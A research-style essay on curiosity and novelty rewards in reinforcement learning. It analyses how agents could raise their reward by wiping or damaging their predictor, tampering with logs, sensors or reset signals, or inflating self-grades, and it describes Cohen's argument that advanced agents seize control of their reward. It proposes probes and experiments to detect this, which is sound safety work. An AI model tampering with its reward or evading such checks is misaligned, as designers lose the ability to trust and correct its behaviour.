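More recent papers study other ways these rewards stop matching experience. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that after many updates to the predictor, the reward no longer separates often-visited states from rarely visited ones. To fix this, it trains the predictor to match a whole distribution of random targets and uses statistics of the result as the bonus. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) takes a similar approach and analyses how the rewards converge, assuming that the targets for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold when neural networks produce the targets. Forgetting complicates the analysis further, because training on one state changes the predictor's output for others.

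The assumption that curiosity rewards only fall is still common. *CIG* describes random network distillation as giving small errors on states the predictor has trained on, with no exception for states it trained on long ago. That description is reasonable for small worlds that the agent keeps revisiting. Bhaskara and Wang found that the method worked like a visit counter on a grid when its input was only the row and column. When the input included random content, the agent kept returning to the noisy squares because each pattern really was new to the predictor.

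All the measurements of forgetting come from small predictors, so they don't show whether a large world model would forget as much. More capacity should reduce forgetting in varied surroundings, and so should training on stored experience, which is common with large models. But an agent that keeps meeting new surroundings will eventually have more experience than any fixed store can hold, and the model can then forget what is no longer stored. Tracking the reward for a fixed set of early observations, as Hwang and colleagues did, would show whether this happens.

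### Looking for an agent that forgets on purpose

The experiments show that predictors forget and that reward for familiar things can return as a result, but not that any agent has learned to cause the forgetting. Yang and colleagues' agent went back to paths that had become rewarding again, but an agent can do that without having left them to make them rewarding again. Evidence that an agent had learned to cause forgetting would have to show it staying away because staying away will raise its reward.

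If an agent's behaviour changes when forgetting continues but no longer affects its reward, that would suggest the reward from forgetting was influencing its behaviour. Suppose one group of robots earns novelty reward from a predictor that forgets the west wing while they are in the east wing. A second group has an identical predictor that forgets just as much, but its reward is based on a separate record of everything the robots have seen. If the first group learns to make long stays in the east wing and the second doesn't, the extra reward from forgetting is the likely reason. The second group would also receive less reward overall, so a third group should get the same amount of extra reward as the first, but at times unrelated to forgetting.

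Published remedies such as replaying old observations and storing separate predictors reduce the forgetting itself, so they don't show whether the agent was causing it. If an agent improves once its predictor stops forgetting, it may have been causing the forgetting, or it may only have been distracted by the rewards that returned when the predictor forgot. Yang and colleagues changed the whole measure of novelty at the same time, so any improvement could have come from that change instead.

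A limited search of preprints up to autumn 2026 found no demonstration of a trained agent that makes its predictor worse to collect novelty reward. Metoyer, whose agents could reset their own artificial needs, names Burda's television, whose channel the agent can change, as the closest earlier example of an intrinsic reward under the agent's control, but changing the channel doesn't damage the predictor. Africa and Ting showed trained models inflating a reward they computed themselves, but that reward was a grade, not a measure of novelty.

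Other recent papers describe the danger without testing for it. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, warn that if a visited state can count as new again, an agent can collect reward by cycling through a few states. They avoid this by measuring novelty with a record that is independent of the agent's memory. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) compares each new screen with a stored collection of earlier ones. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that an agent rewarded for its influence over what happens next might learn to fill a notebook with random symbols. He thinks agents can probably get stuck on such easy sources of reward under any information-based objective, and proposes limiting their energy so they have to move on.

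The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that agents won't learn to increase their reward by forgetting. The search also found no experiment in which researchers gave an agent a way to do this and the agent failed to learn it.

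## Choosing what novelty is measured against

Suppose two robots enter the same workshop, and one has already worked in another just like it. Their cameras record the same scene, but the newcomer learns a lot from it and the other robot learns almost nothing. A novelty reward therefore needs a reference, the model or record used to decide whether an observation is new. The reference is usually the agent's own predictor, which the agent can damage to get more reward. The alternatives differ in whether erasing what the agent has learned still increases its reward, whether repeated observations stop being rewarded, what resources they need, and what they miss.

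### The case for the agent's own model

Schmidhuber defines novelty relative to a "subjective observer". A pattern is new to an observer only while the observer can learn it but hasn't yet. In one of his examples, every red box contains an unfamiliar geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and every blue box contains random noise. An agent rewarded for its own learning progress only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. If the patterns were too hard for the agent to learn, the red boxes would be no better for it than the blue ones, and we could only find that out by examining the agent's own model.

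Measuring novelty against the agent's own model also ties the reward to what the agent has yet to learn. A larger outside model might learn a pattern from two examples when the agent's network needs two thousand, so the reward would run out while the agent still had nearly everything to learn. If the agent forgets something by accident, its own prediction errors rise, and the higher reward leads it to relearn what it forgot, much as the agent in *CURIOUS* returned to practising a skill it had lost.

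The reward is the same whether the agent forgets by accident or on purpose. In the room that always shows A, the agent earns 6.66 bits of surprise in 100 steps by only watching, and 53.3 bits by wiping its predictor after every second look. Measuring novelty against an outside reference can remove that gain, but the reward then no longer reflects what the agent can still learn.

### Snapshots and fixed targets

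The simplest outside reference is a copy of the predictor, frozen before the agent learns anything. Like any predictor that never learns, it gives the agent 1 bit for every A, so staring at the screen for 100 steps earns 100 bits. Repeating two looks and a wipe would earn only 67 bits, because the agent sees nothing during the 33 wipes. Wiping now reduces the reward, but the agent still gets the full bit each time it sees the same A.

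A designer might take a fresh snapshot periodically, but this can be worse than having none. Suppose the program copies the agent's predictor every ten steps. An agent that only watches earns 10 bits from the first copy and 13.8 bits over the whole run. If it instead wipes its predictor just before each new copy, every copy is untrained. With nine wipes and 91 looks, it earns 91 bits, compared with the 53.3 it could get when its own predictor set the reward directly. It earns more because each wipe now raises the reward for the next nine or ten looks.

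In random network distillation, only the target network is fixed. The network trained to imitate it can forget, as Hwang and colleagues found, and a wipe restores the full error, which is the agent's reward. Suppose the error starts at 1 and halves with each look at the same observation. Over 100 steps, an agent that only watched would earn just under 2, while an agent that repeatedly looked twice and then spent one unrewarded step on a wipe would earn 50.5.

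Burda and colleagues consider the opposite failure, in which a very powerful learner matches the target on every input, including those it has never seen. The agent would then earn no reward for finding something new. Their experiment with handwritten digits suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far.

### Archives and counters

An archive keeps every observation permanently, and the agent earns reward only for observations not yet in it. In the room, the first A earns a point and the rest earn nothing, with or without wipes. A protected table of visit counts makes the reward fade more gradually. If the nth look earns a bonus of 1/√n, the total is 18.6 for 100 looks and 15.0 for the 67 looks that the wiping schedule leaves time for.

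Both need a rule for deciding when two observations are the same. Requiring an exact match rarely works with a camera, which almost never records an identical image twice, and it means every new pattern of static counts as novel. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes a memory that instead rewards observations the agent would need many steps to reach from those already stored. This is closer to what a designer wants, but the program has to estimate the number of steps, and searching the memory takes longer as it grows.

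Software can provide a ready-made archive. Tian and colleagues have web applications record which lines, branches, statements and functions of their code have run. A step earns a reward of 1 if it runs any code for the first time and 0 otherwise. Returning the browser to the start page doesn't clear this record, so restarting doesn't make old code rewarding again.

A permanent record also gives the agent a reason to remember what it has tried, because repeating something it has forgotten wastes steps. Tian and colleagues' agent keeps a compressed trace of every earlier step. On ten applications held out of training, it ran new code on an average of 20.7 steps out of 50, while two other openly available agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Tian and colleagues suggest that those two stalled because they discard parts of their history, but the three agents also differ in their underlying models and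 training. The experiment also doesn't test what an agent would learn by pursuing the reward through trial and error, because Tian and colleagues trained theirs to imitate another model's exploration, using only the part of each episode up to the last step that ran new code.

Code coverage also misses a lot. An agent that opens a hundred different product pages may run the same code each time and earn no reward after the first, while triggering a decorative animation counts as a discovery because it runs new code.

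### A second model trained on the whole log

A designer can instead implement the honestly trained predictor by training a separate scorer on a complete log of the agent's observations. In the room, 100 looks still earn 6.66 bits, but the wiping schedule earns 6.09 bits instead of 53.3, because wipes don't affect the scorer and leave time for only 67 looks. Wiping therefore reduces the agent's reward, and the reward for repeated looks still dwindles.

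The scorer is usually a neural network too, so it can forget. Replaying old observations helps, but it matters which ones are replayed. *Combining Experience Replay with Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2019) keeps its scorer separate from the networks that choose and evaluate actions, and doesn't train it on replayed experience. The program mostly replays uncommon states, so training the scorer on them would make them seem common.

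Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, avoid retraining altogether. Their scorer is a sequence model that they train on many environments of the same kind and then freeze. They give it the agent's history as input and compute the reward from its predictions, which depend on that history. In the one-symbol room, an ideal scorer trained on screens with every possible rate of As would give the same rewards of 6.66 and 6.09 bits.

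They also prove that such a scorer's average surprise equals the information gain plus whatever randomness would remain if the agent knew its environment exactly, so the agent is still rewarded for watching static. They further prove that ordinary learning progress generally can't be computed from the scorer's predictions alone.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose hiding one observation from the record and measuring how much worse the scorer then predicts everything that came later. If the result of each action doesn't depend on the current state, this measure approaches the true information gain as the record gets longer. In other environments it stays biased, because an observation can help predict the next one without revealing anything lasting about the world. A robot that sees which corridor it is in can better predict the next door, even if it already has a complete map. The proofs also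 assume that the scorer makes the best possible predictions from its record. A long-lived agent would eventually produce a longer record than the scorer can read.

Any separate scorer requires a second model and storage for the log. Schmidhuber considers storage a minor obstacle, since a century of high-resolution video would soon be cheap to store. He suggests doing some of the slow testing on the whole history during occasional "sleep" phases.

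### People and public records

The reference could also be what people already know, as recorded in published findings or judged by experts. If the room's manual states that the screen always shows A, the agent gets no reward for looking at the screen, whatever it does to its predictor. This suits an agent meant to make discoveries for other people, but not a robot that has to learn its way around a building, because the building's owners already know where everything is. The record must also include the agent's own findings. Otherwise, like a frozen snapshot, it would reward the agent again each time the agent repeats an unpublished discovery.

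Expert judgements take a lot of work to collect. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose hypotheses about a dataset and test them by writing and running code. Three people with graduate training in science or engineering rated each of 1,620 hypotheses, giving nearly 5,000 ratings for each question they answered. A single search tests 500 hypotheses.

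When the search rewarded changes in a language model's beliefs, the raters agreed with the system that a result was surprising in 67% of cases. (That is slightly higher than the figures for raters with low, medium or high familiarity with the topic, so it can't be a simple average of them.) When the search instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%. The raters' scores for interest stayed between 0.73 and 0.76 under all four rewards. So people can usefully check an automatic reference, but asking them whether a result is "interesting" may be too vague.

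The table below compares the references in the one-symbol room. The second column of totals uses the schedule of two looks and a wipe throughout.

| Reference | 100 looks | 67 looks and 33 wipes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own predictor | 6.66 bits | 53.3 bits | Little beyond the agent's own training | Whether the agent once knew something |
| Snapshot from before learning | 100 bits | 67 bits | One stored copy | Everything learned since |
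| Random target, if each look halves the error | 2.0 | 50.5 | Two extra networks | Whether the imitating network once knew something |
| Permanent archive | 1 point | 1 point | Storage and search | Differences that its matching rule ignores |
| Protected count table | 18.6 | 15.0 | Storage | Differences that its matching rule ignores |
| Scorer trained on the full log | 6.66 bits | 6.09 bits | A second model and a complete log | What the agent itself still has to learn |
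| Public record that covers the room | 0 bits | 0 bits | Expert time and upkeep | Things people know but the agent doesn't |

### What an outside reference leaves open

An outside scorer can reward an agent for things it already knows. If the robot arrives from the factory with an accurate map and the scorer starts blank, the robot earns forty points for touring the building and learns nothing. Conversely, after an accidental wipe, the robot needs to relearn the building, but the scorer gives no reward for it. In that case, the program can retrain the robot's predictor from the log without using any reward.

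The log also records whatever the sensors deliver. Suppose the agent in the room can loosen its camera cable, so that every look shows A or B at random although the screen still shows A. The scorer's estimates settle near equal probabilities for the two letters, and the agent keeps receiving a reward of about 1 bit per look. Its total reward over 100 steps averages about 102 bits, fifteen times what it would be with a working camera. Rewarding the scorer's information gain instead of its surprise would give the agent far less, since the only thing to learn about the flicker is how often each letter appears.

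A better reference doesn't make novelty useful either. The exact pattern of scratches on every desk in the building may be new to the robot, its scorer and the public, and still be useful to nobody.

### Memories that designers clear on purpose

Some designers want familiar places to become rewarding again. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that once the bonus for a place has faded for good, an agent has no incentive to return, even if it could learn something by going on from there. The paper's agent compares each observation with a memory that starts empty in every episode. A state visited thousands of times therefore earns as much as a new one, provided the agent hasn't been there in the current episode.

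Random network distillation supplies a second, lifelong measure of novelty that multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, so forgetting in that network could increase a bonus at most fivefold. Because the bonus never fades, Badia and colleagues train a family of policies that give it different weights, including one that ignores it and pursues only the task. Their agent was the first to score in the Atari game Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, averaging 8,400 points.

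Whether clearing the memory helps depends on how similar the episodes are. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tested this in a game where the agent has to cross several rooms and dies if it touches the lava walls. One bonus depended on how often the agent had visited each pair of map coordinates throughout training. The other rewarded the first visit to each pair in an episode. The table gives average task rewards over five runs.

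| Number of different maps | Lifelong count | Count cleared each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With many maps, the lifelong count treats the top-left corner of a new map as familiar because the agent has visited that corner of other maps. On a single map with many corridors, the result reversed: the lifelong count averaged 0.96 and the cleared count 0.10. A cleared count rewards the agent as much for entering the same dead end in every episode as for entering a corridor it has never tried.

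What the program counts can matter as much as when it clears the count. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages, which mean the same thing on every map, instead of coordinates, the lifelong count reached 0.99 with unlimited maps, compared with 0.59 for the cleared count. Multiplying a lifelong bonus by an episodic one gave more consistent results across settings.

An agent can gain by ending episodes if its total reward carries over from one episode to the next. Suppose that in the one-symbol room, ending an episode erases the scorer's memory and restarting takes one step. If the total covers only one episode, the agent earns 1.585 bits by ending it after two looks and 6.66 bits by staying for 100. If the total carries over, ending an episode works like a wipe, and the agent can earn 53.3 bits in 100 steps by doing so repeatedly.

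Burda and colleagues keep adding to an agent's novelty total after a game ends, because otherwise a curious agent treats losing a game as losing all future novelty and becomes too cautious. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on novelty alone explored more rooms when the total continued across games. This suits their reward because the predictor keeps what it has learned when a new game starts. They stop the total for the game's own points when a game ends, since an agent could otherwise collect points near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat. A novelty memory that clears with each episode allows the same exploit, so a designer who uses one should also stop the novelty total when the episode ends.

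Some methods use an episodic memory to prevent a smaller cycle. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests one such method, NovelD, which rewards the agent for moving from a familiar place to a less familiar one, but only on its first visit to the new place in that episode. Suppose the lifelong novelty is 0.2 on one side of a doorway and 0.8 on the other. Moving to the more novel side gives a reward of 0.6, and moving back gives zero because the formula discards negative changes. Without the first-visit rule, the agent could step back and forth and collect 0.6 on each entry until the predictor learned the second room.

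### Remembering past surprises

Le and colleagues' surprise memory measures novelty against earlier prediction errors. Each error is a list of numbers, the difference between the prediction and what the predictor received. A second network learns to reproduce these lists, and the agent's reward is that network's error in doing so. A large surprise therefore earns little reward if it resembles earlier ones.

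The test used a maze where the agent could look at random static at any time. Adding the memory to random network distillation raised its score by about 25%, to about 0.9, while an agent with no novelty reward scored 0.85. The advantage is small, though the maze was meant to mislead curious agents.

A memory of surprises could also reduce the reward from wiping. In the one-symbol room, the probability that the predictor fails to predict A is 1/2 at the first look, then 1/3, then 1/4. A wipe resets it to 1/2, but the memory has already recorded that error, so with an ideal memory the agent would get no reward for repeating the sequence.

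An agent might avoid this by scrambling its predictor with random numbers instead of restoring the predictor's original state, because the errors would be different. Le and colleagues report that the second network can learn to copy patternless errors straight to its output, so the agent might still earn little reward. But the second network can also forget, and wiping it together with the predictor would restore the reward.

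### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Some methods for training language models by reinforcement learning now also use novelty rewards, to encourage the model to try different kinds of answer. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that visit counts don't suit such a large space of possible texts, and that random network distillation requires extra networks, which complicate training at this scale. It instead uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent a text. An answer gets a larger bonus if its hidden states differ from those of other answers.

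*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts this bonus and compares each answer only with the others in the current batch. If seven of eight answers are alike and the eighth points in an unrelated direction, its score is about seven times that of each of the others. The program then standardises the scores and adds a tenth of the result to the main reward.

When novelty is measured against the current batch, the reference changes with each batch but doesn't learn from earlier ones. An answer that the model has given a thousand times counts as novel if it is rare in the current batch, so repeating old answers may always be able to earn a bonus again. But if the program standardises the scores within each batch, they always average zero, so the model can't raise its average bonus by forgetting. If the hidden states come from the model in training, it may still influence which answers count as different.

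Other methods measure novelty against the model itself, which changes throughout training. *CDE* (2025) bases its bonus on perplexity, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the text it wrote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise rewards reasoning steps that had a low probability under the model. When training reinforces an unusual answer, the answer becomes more probable and its bonus falls. But a model could keep its bonus high through a form of self-induced novelty, in which it gives a lower probability to answers that used to be likely.

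Both methods limit the bonus for other reasons. *CDE* warns that a model might otherwise produce improbable but poor answers, and caps the bonus at a fixed proportion of the original reward, so an answer whose original reward is zero gets no bonus. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* adds a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely words or word fragments don't dominate the reward. A cap also limits what a model could gain by becoming less certain, though it doesn't remove the incentive.

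### Discovery systems that score a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* measures novelty by asking a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, testing the hypothesis on data, and asking again with the results. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are "true" before the test and 9 of 10 after it. The system combines the answers with a neutral starting estimate, and the model's measured belief rises from 25% to 55%, which counts as a surprise because it crosses 50%. A search algorithm then balances testing more hypotheses related to earlier surprises against less explored ones.

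The reference is frozen because the language model's parameters stay the same throughout the search and the system elicits the model's initial belief about each hypothesis without mentioning earlier findings. Erasing those findings would therefore not raise the reward, but the search can still earn reward by repeating them, as with the frozen snapshot in the one-symbol room. The system removes duplicates only after the search has used up its budget, and even then it keeps hypotheses that merely follow from earlier ones.

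A follow-up paper, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson et al., 2026), measured how often this happens. Experts judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so these may not have been real surprises. The follow-up therefore gives the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, this reduced the average number of surprises from 85.1 to 53.3, or by about 37%.

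Updating the reference removed more than half of the original surprises, but it also mistakenly created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Giving the model every earlier finding left more surprises than giving it only the 25 most similar, and used over eight times as many tokens in longer runs. So a complete log isn't enough if the scorer can't use it well.

Changing the reference didn't improve the search by itself. When Agarwal and colleagues used the updated beliefs as the reward, the system found almost the same number of results that were still surprising in light of earlier findings. When they also changed how it chose the next hypothesis, it found about 41 more per run of 500 hypotheses, an increase of 31%. The revised system skips hypotheses when earlier findings have already shifted the model's belief about them, gives priority to those unlike anything it has tested, and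 removes duplicates during the search. Some of the gain may come from how they measured success, because the measure and the selection rule use the same 25 retrieved findings.

The updated reference learns from a log that the system writes, so the system can influence it. A faulty analysis enters the log as a finding and distorts later beliefs. The system could also reword an old hypothesis so that retrieval misses the earlier result and the hypothesis counts as surprising again. Neither version trains the language model on the reward, so the model would not learn such a trick from one run to the next, though the search might favour it within a run. Conversely, Agarwal and colleagues point out that remembering earlier findings may stop the system from retesting a hypothesis when stronger or conflicting evidence would justify it.

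## Protecting the scorer and testing for the failure

An outside reference removes the reward for forgetting only if the agent can't tamper with the reference. Suppose the robot's designer measures novelty against a separate log but keeps that log on the robot's computer. Deleting the log then increases the robot's reward, just as deleting the map did. The designer has to work out which parts of the system affect the reward, which of those the agent can access, and whether a trained agent exploits any of them.

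### What the agent must not be able to change

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) drew causal diagrams of agents that are part of their own environment. They marked six things such an agent might alter: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the observations, the function that produces them, the agent's beliefs, and the rule that updates those beliefs. The agent has a reason to alter one of these only if doing so would affect its reward. If reward comes directly from the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its observations. A novelty reward depends on both the observations and the beliefs the program compares them with, so all six are at risk.

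Majha and colleagues illustrate belief tampering with a cleaning robot that earns reward for believing a room is tidy. The robot could overwrite that belief in memory or replace the subroutine that updates it. They think it is unclear whether exact Bayesian updating would remove the incentive to tamper. It probably wouldn't, since an edit to memory bypasses the updating rule, however good that rule is. A robot rewarded for novelty would instead make its stored belief less certain.

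The table adapts their list to a separate scorer that learns, which adds the log, the choice of training data and the reset signal.

| Part | What the agent gains by changing it | Protection | How ordinary activity changes it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward formula and total | Any reward it likes | A separate machine | It doesn't |
| Scorer's weights and learning rate | Familiar things become surprising | A separate machine, with saved copies | Training on each new observation changes the weights |
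| Log | Old observations count as new | Storage that allows additions but no edits | Every step adds an entry |
| Sensor path | Readings that nothing can predict | Sealed cables and a second sensor | Movement, dirt and wear |
| Choice of training data | The scorer neglects some places | A fixed sampling rule | Every movement selects data |
| Reset signal | The scorer's memory clears on demand | A clock the agent can't affect | Crashes and flat batteries end episodes |

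In a simulation, the formula, weights and log are easy to protect because the designer can leave out any command that reaches them. Protecting them takes more care when the agent can run code on the machine where they are stored.

The sensor path is harder to protect, because the robot has to be able to move its camera to be useful. If it knocks the cable loose, that may be an accident or a habit that training has reinforced. The reset signal is also hard to protect if episodes end when the battery runs out, because the robot can end an episode by staying away from the charger. Resetting on a fixed schedule removes that option, but a robot that gets stuck then stays stuck until the next reset.

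### Choosing data when the memory is locked

Under the definition Majha and colleagues propose, an agent that acts only on the state of the world isn't wireheading. The robot that spends a month in the east wing acts only on that state, but its scorer still gets worse.

Even a scorer that never forgets can be vulnerable to this. Suppose one screen always shows A, another always shows B, and the agent chooses which to look at. The scorer receives the symbols but not the agent's choice, and estimates probabilities by the same rule as in the one-symbol room. An agent that looks at the first screen 100 times earns 6.66 bits, while one that looks at each screen 50 times, in any order, earns 103 bits. The agent can predict every letter from its own choice, but the scorer can't. If the designer gives the scorer that choice as an input, it learns the two screens separately, and the total for 50 looks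 at each falls to 11.3 bits.

An agent can also exploit the scorer's limited storage. Suppose the scorer stores only the thirty most recent room visits and gives a point for any room not among them. A robot that tours all forty rooms in a fixed order returns to each room after its previous visit there has been dropped from the store, so it earns a point at every step forever without writing to the store directly.

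The scorer could instead keep a random sample of the whole history. But if the robot spends 99% of its time in one wing, about 99% of the sample will come from that wing. Sampling equally from each wing fixes this if someone has defined the wings in advance, but no sampling rule can supply observations the robot avoided making.

### Re-scoring a fixed set of observations

Since the designer can't block every way the agent could damage the predictor, the next step is to watch for damage. The simplest check uses a probe set, a fixed collection of recorded observations. At regular intervals, the program copies the predictor, gives the copy each recording with the context the predictor normally receives, and measures its error. These measurements must not train the predictor or count towards reward, and the agent shouldn't have access to the recordings.

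The set should include places the agent visits often, places it left long ago, places it has never been, and pure static. Ordinary forgetting, as in Hwang and colleagues' James Bond runs, should gradually raise the error for places the agent left long ago. If the error for every familiar place jumps back to its untrained level between two checks, something has reset or corrupted the predictor. The static is a control. Its average error should settle early and stay there, so a later shift suggests a change in the measurement itself, such as a new scaling of the inputs.

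A real change in the world can cause a false alarm. If the building's owners move the desks and the robot learns the new arrangement, its error on the old recordings goes up even though its map has improved. The designer can check by having someone else record the rooms again. A low error on the new recordings means the predictor is fine.

The probe set also does not detect blinding. A robot that has disabled its door-number sensor may still do well on recordings that include the door numbers, because its predictor is intact. To detect it, the designer needs to compare the robot's live readings with those from an independent sensor.

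### Scoring the same behaviour twice

The probe set shows whether the predictor has got worse, but not how much reward the agent gained as a result. To measure this, the designer can save copies of the predictor during training and later score the same stretch of behaviour with both the current predictor and an archived one.

Suppose two agents in the one-symbol room each look ten times, after which their predictors assign A a probability of 11/12 and the program archives a copy of each. Over the next 90 steps, the first agent only watches. It receives 3.2 bits of reward from its own predictor, which keeps learning, but would receive 11.3 from the archived copy, which doesn't. The second agent wipes its predictor and then looks twice, repeating this cycle thirty times. It receives 47.5 bits from its own predictor but would receive only 7.5 from the archived copy. The gap between the two rewards,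 current minus archived, is −8.1 bits for the first agent and +40.0 for the second.

| What happened | Current predictor's error | Archived predictor's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found something new | High | High | Near zero |
| The agent watched static | High | High | Near zero |
| The world changed and the agent relearned it | Low | High | Negative |
| The predictor forgot or suffered damage | High | Low | Positive |
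| The world changed, then changed back | High | Low | Positive |

The last row is a false alarm. If the owners put the desks back, an old copy of the map is more accurate than the current one, even though neither is damaged. A single archived copy can also mislead because it happens to be unusually good or bad at something, so it is better to use several. Each copy needs the input scaling that was in use when the program saved it.

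A positive gap shows that the agent received more reward because its predictor had forgotten something, but not whether that extra reward caused the agent's behaviour. To test this, the designer has to change whether forgetting increases the reward and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Two experiments to borrow from

Two published experiments on wireheading are useful models, although neither tests a novelty reward.

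Majha and colleagues extended the AIXIjs gridworlds, using square grids from seven to twenty tiles wide. The agent again has to find a reward dispenser, losing a little reward for each move and more for hitting a wall. A blue tile lets it tamper. In the original demonstration, the tile replaces the reward signal. In one new version, it changes the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward. In the other two, the tile makes the agent see rewards wherever it goes, either by replacing its observations or by changing the function that produces them.

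The agents used the tile in all four versions, but not in every run, because limited computing power sometimes kept them from noticing the opportunity. With a long enough planning horizon, they used it consistently, so an agent that ignores such a tile may not be planning far enough ahead. Majha and colleagues give no success rates. They describe belief tampering, the closest of their cases to self-induced novelty, but didn't simulate it.

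Africa and Ting offer a better design for the comparison. Besides summarising and arithmetic, they trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, the model only did the task, and an outside measure set its reward. In the Honest condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade was not used. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade affected the reward.

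In the Honest condition, where grades didn't affect reward, models graded themselves about accurately, or too harshly, on arithmetic and film reviews. In Selfgrade, where grades did affect reward, their grades for film reviews exceeded their accuracy by about 0.20. The excess was much larger on summaries, and more than half of it remained in Honest, which Africa and Ting attribute to overconfidence. But training in Honest still adjusted the grading step, because each update covered both the answer and the grade, so it would help to know how the models graded themselves before any training. Without the Honest condition, it would have been easy to blame the whole excess on the reward. A test of wiping likewise needs a condition in which the wipe works but doesn't increase reward.

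Their proof applies less well to a wipe. It assumes that tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1 and that honest work averages at most some value r below 1. The best policy is then to tamper at every step, whatever the discount rate, because each honest step earns at least 1 − r less on average. A wipe doesn't meet the first assumption, since it earns nothing until the agent looks at something again.

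### A grid with a button that wipes the predictor

The test needs only a simulated five-by-five grid with a different picture on each tile. The agent starts in a corner and has 250 steps. At each step it can move to a neighbouring tile or press a button that wipes the predictor's memory. It earns one point for moving onto a tile whose picture the predictor hasn't been shown since the last wipe, and loses 0.1 points for each button press. The agent can see which tiles are in the predictor's memory, so that it doesn't fail for lack of information. The wipe is harmless because the predictor only computes the reward, and the agent can still find its way around.

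Without the button, the agent can earn at most 25 points. With it, the best plan is to follow a path through the other 24 tiles, wipe, and walk back the same way. Over 250 steps, this plan earns 240 points, minus 0.9 for the nine button presses.

The designer trains separate agents on three versions. In the first, the button wipes the predictor that sets the reward, so pressing it increases the reward. In the second, the button still wipes the predictor, but the reward comes from a permanent record of every picture seen. In the third, the button does nothing. A fourth group could receive as much reward as the first, but at times unrelated to the button, as in the earlier comparison of robots in the east wing.

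| Explanation | Wiping pays | Wipe works but doesn't pay | Button does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wipes to get reward | About nine presses, each after a full tour | Almost none | Almost none |
| The agent presses at random | Similar rate | Similar rate | Similar rate |
| The agent presses to change what it sees | Frequent presses | Frequent presses | Almost none |
| The agent never learns what the button is for | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

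Without the small penalty for each press, an agent in the second version that has seen all 25 tiles earns no reward whatever it does, so it may choose among its five commands at random. It would then press the button about 50 times in 250 steps, more than five times as often as an agent following the best wiping plan. A designer who only counted presses would conclude that agents wipe more when wiping earns no reward. The timing of the presses also helps identify agents that wipe for reward, because only they have a reason to wait until they have finished a tour.

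If no agent presses the button, the designer should check that the agents could have learned to press it. The designer can force presses in some training episodes so that the agents experience the reward that follows, and can also vary how far ahead the agents look, following Majha and colleagues. If agents still don't press the button when doing so would earn them more reward, that is some evidence that agents trained this way don't learn to respond to the incentive.

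Once an agent has learned to wipe, the designer can switch it to the permanent record and continue training. If reward was sustaining the presses, they should die out. A trained policy may keep pressing for a while even without the reward, so the first few episodes are weak evidence.

A positive result would show only that this kind of agent can learn to wipe the predictor when a single command does it. To test whether the agent could also learn to spend a month in the east wing, the designer could replace the button with a predictor that gradually forgets whichever half of the grid the agent isn't in.

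### Whether an outside scorer only moves the target

Even if agents stop pressing the button when a permanent record sets the reward, a more capable agent might attack the record instead. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue more generally in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that sufficiently advanced agents would try to interfere with how their reward is provided. The designer intends the reward to convey information about something in the world, but the agent may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself, and no observation can prove it wrong.

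Cohen explains the reasoning in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly reporting how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far fits two explanations equally well. The reward could be either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

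Cohen gives six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values finding out which hypothesis is right. It doesn't initially think the box is far more plausible than the camera, and it can test the difference with little effort. The last two assumptions are that the agent can take some action to gain lasting control over its reward, and that an advanced agent will usually beat a weaker opponent in a contest it can win.

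The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that earns reward when its camera detects a smile. If all six assumptions hold, the agent will try to guard the camera against anyone who might interfere. It might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, then eliminate anyone who might remove it. An article in The Decoder applies the argument, under the same assumptions, to any reinforcement learner that can intervene in its own feedback.

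An outside novelty scorer has the same problem as the box. The designer wants the reward to mean that the robot has discovered something, but the robot's experience is equally consistent with the reward being whatever number the scorer sends. The robot could test which is true by making a film and showing it to the scorer.

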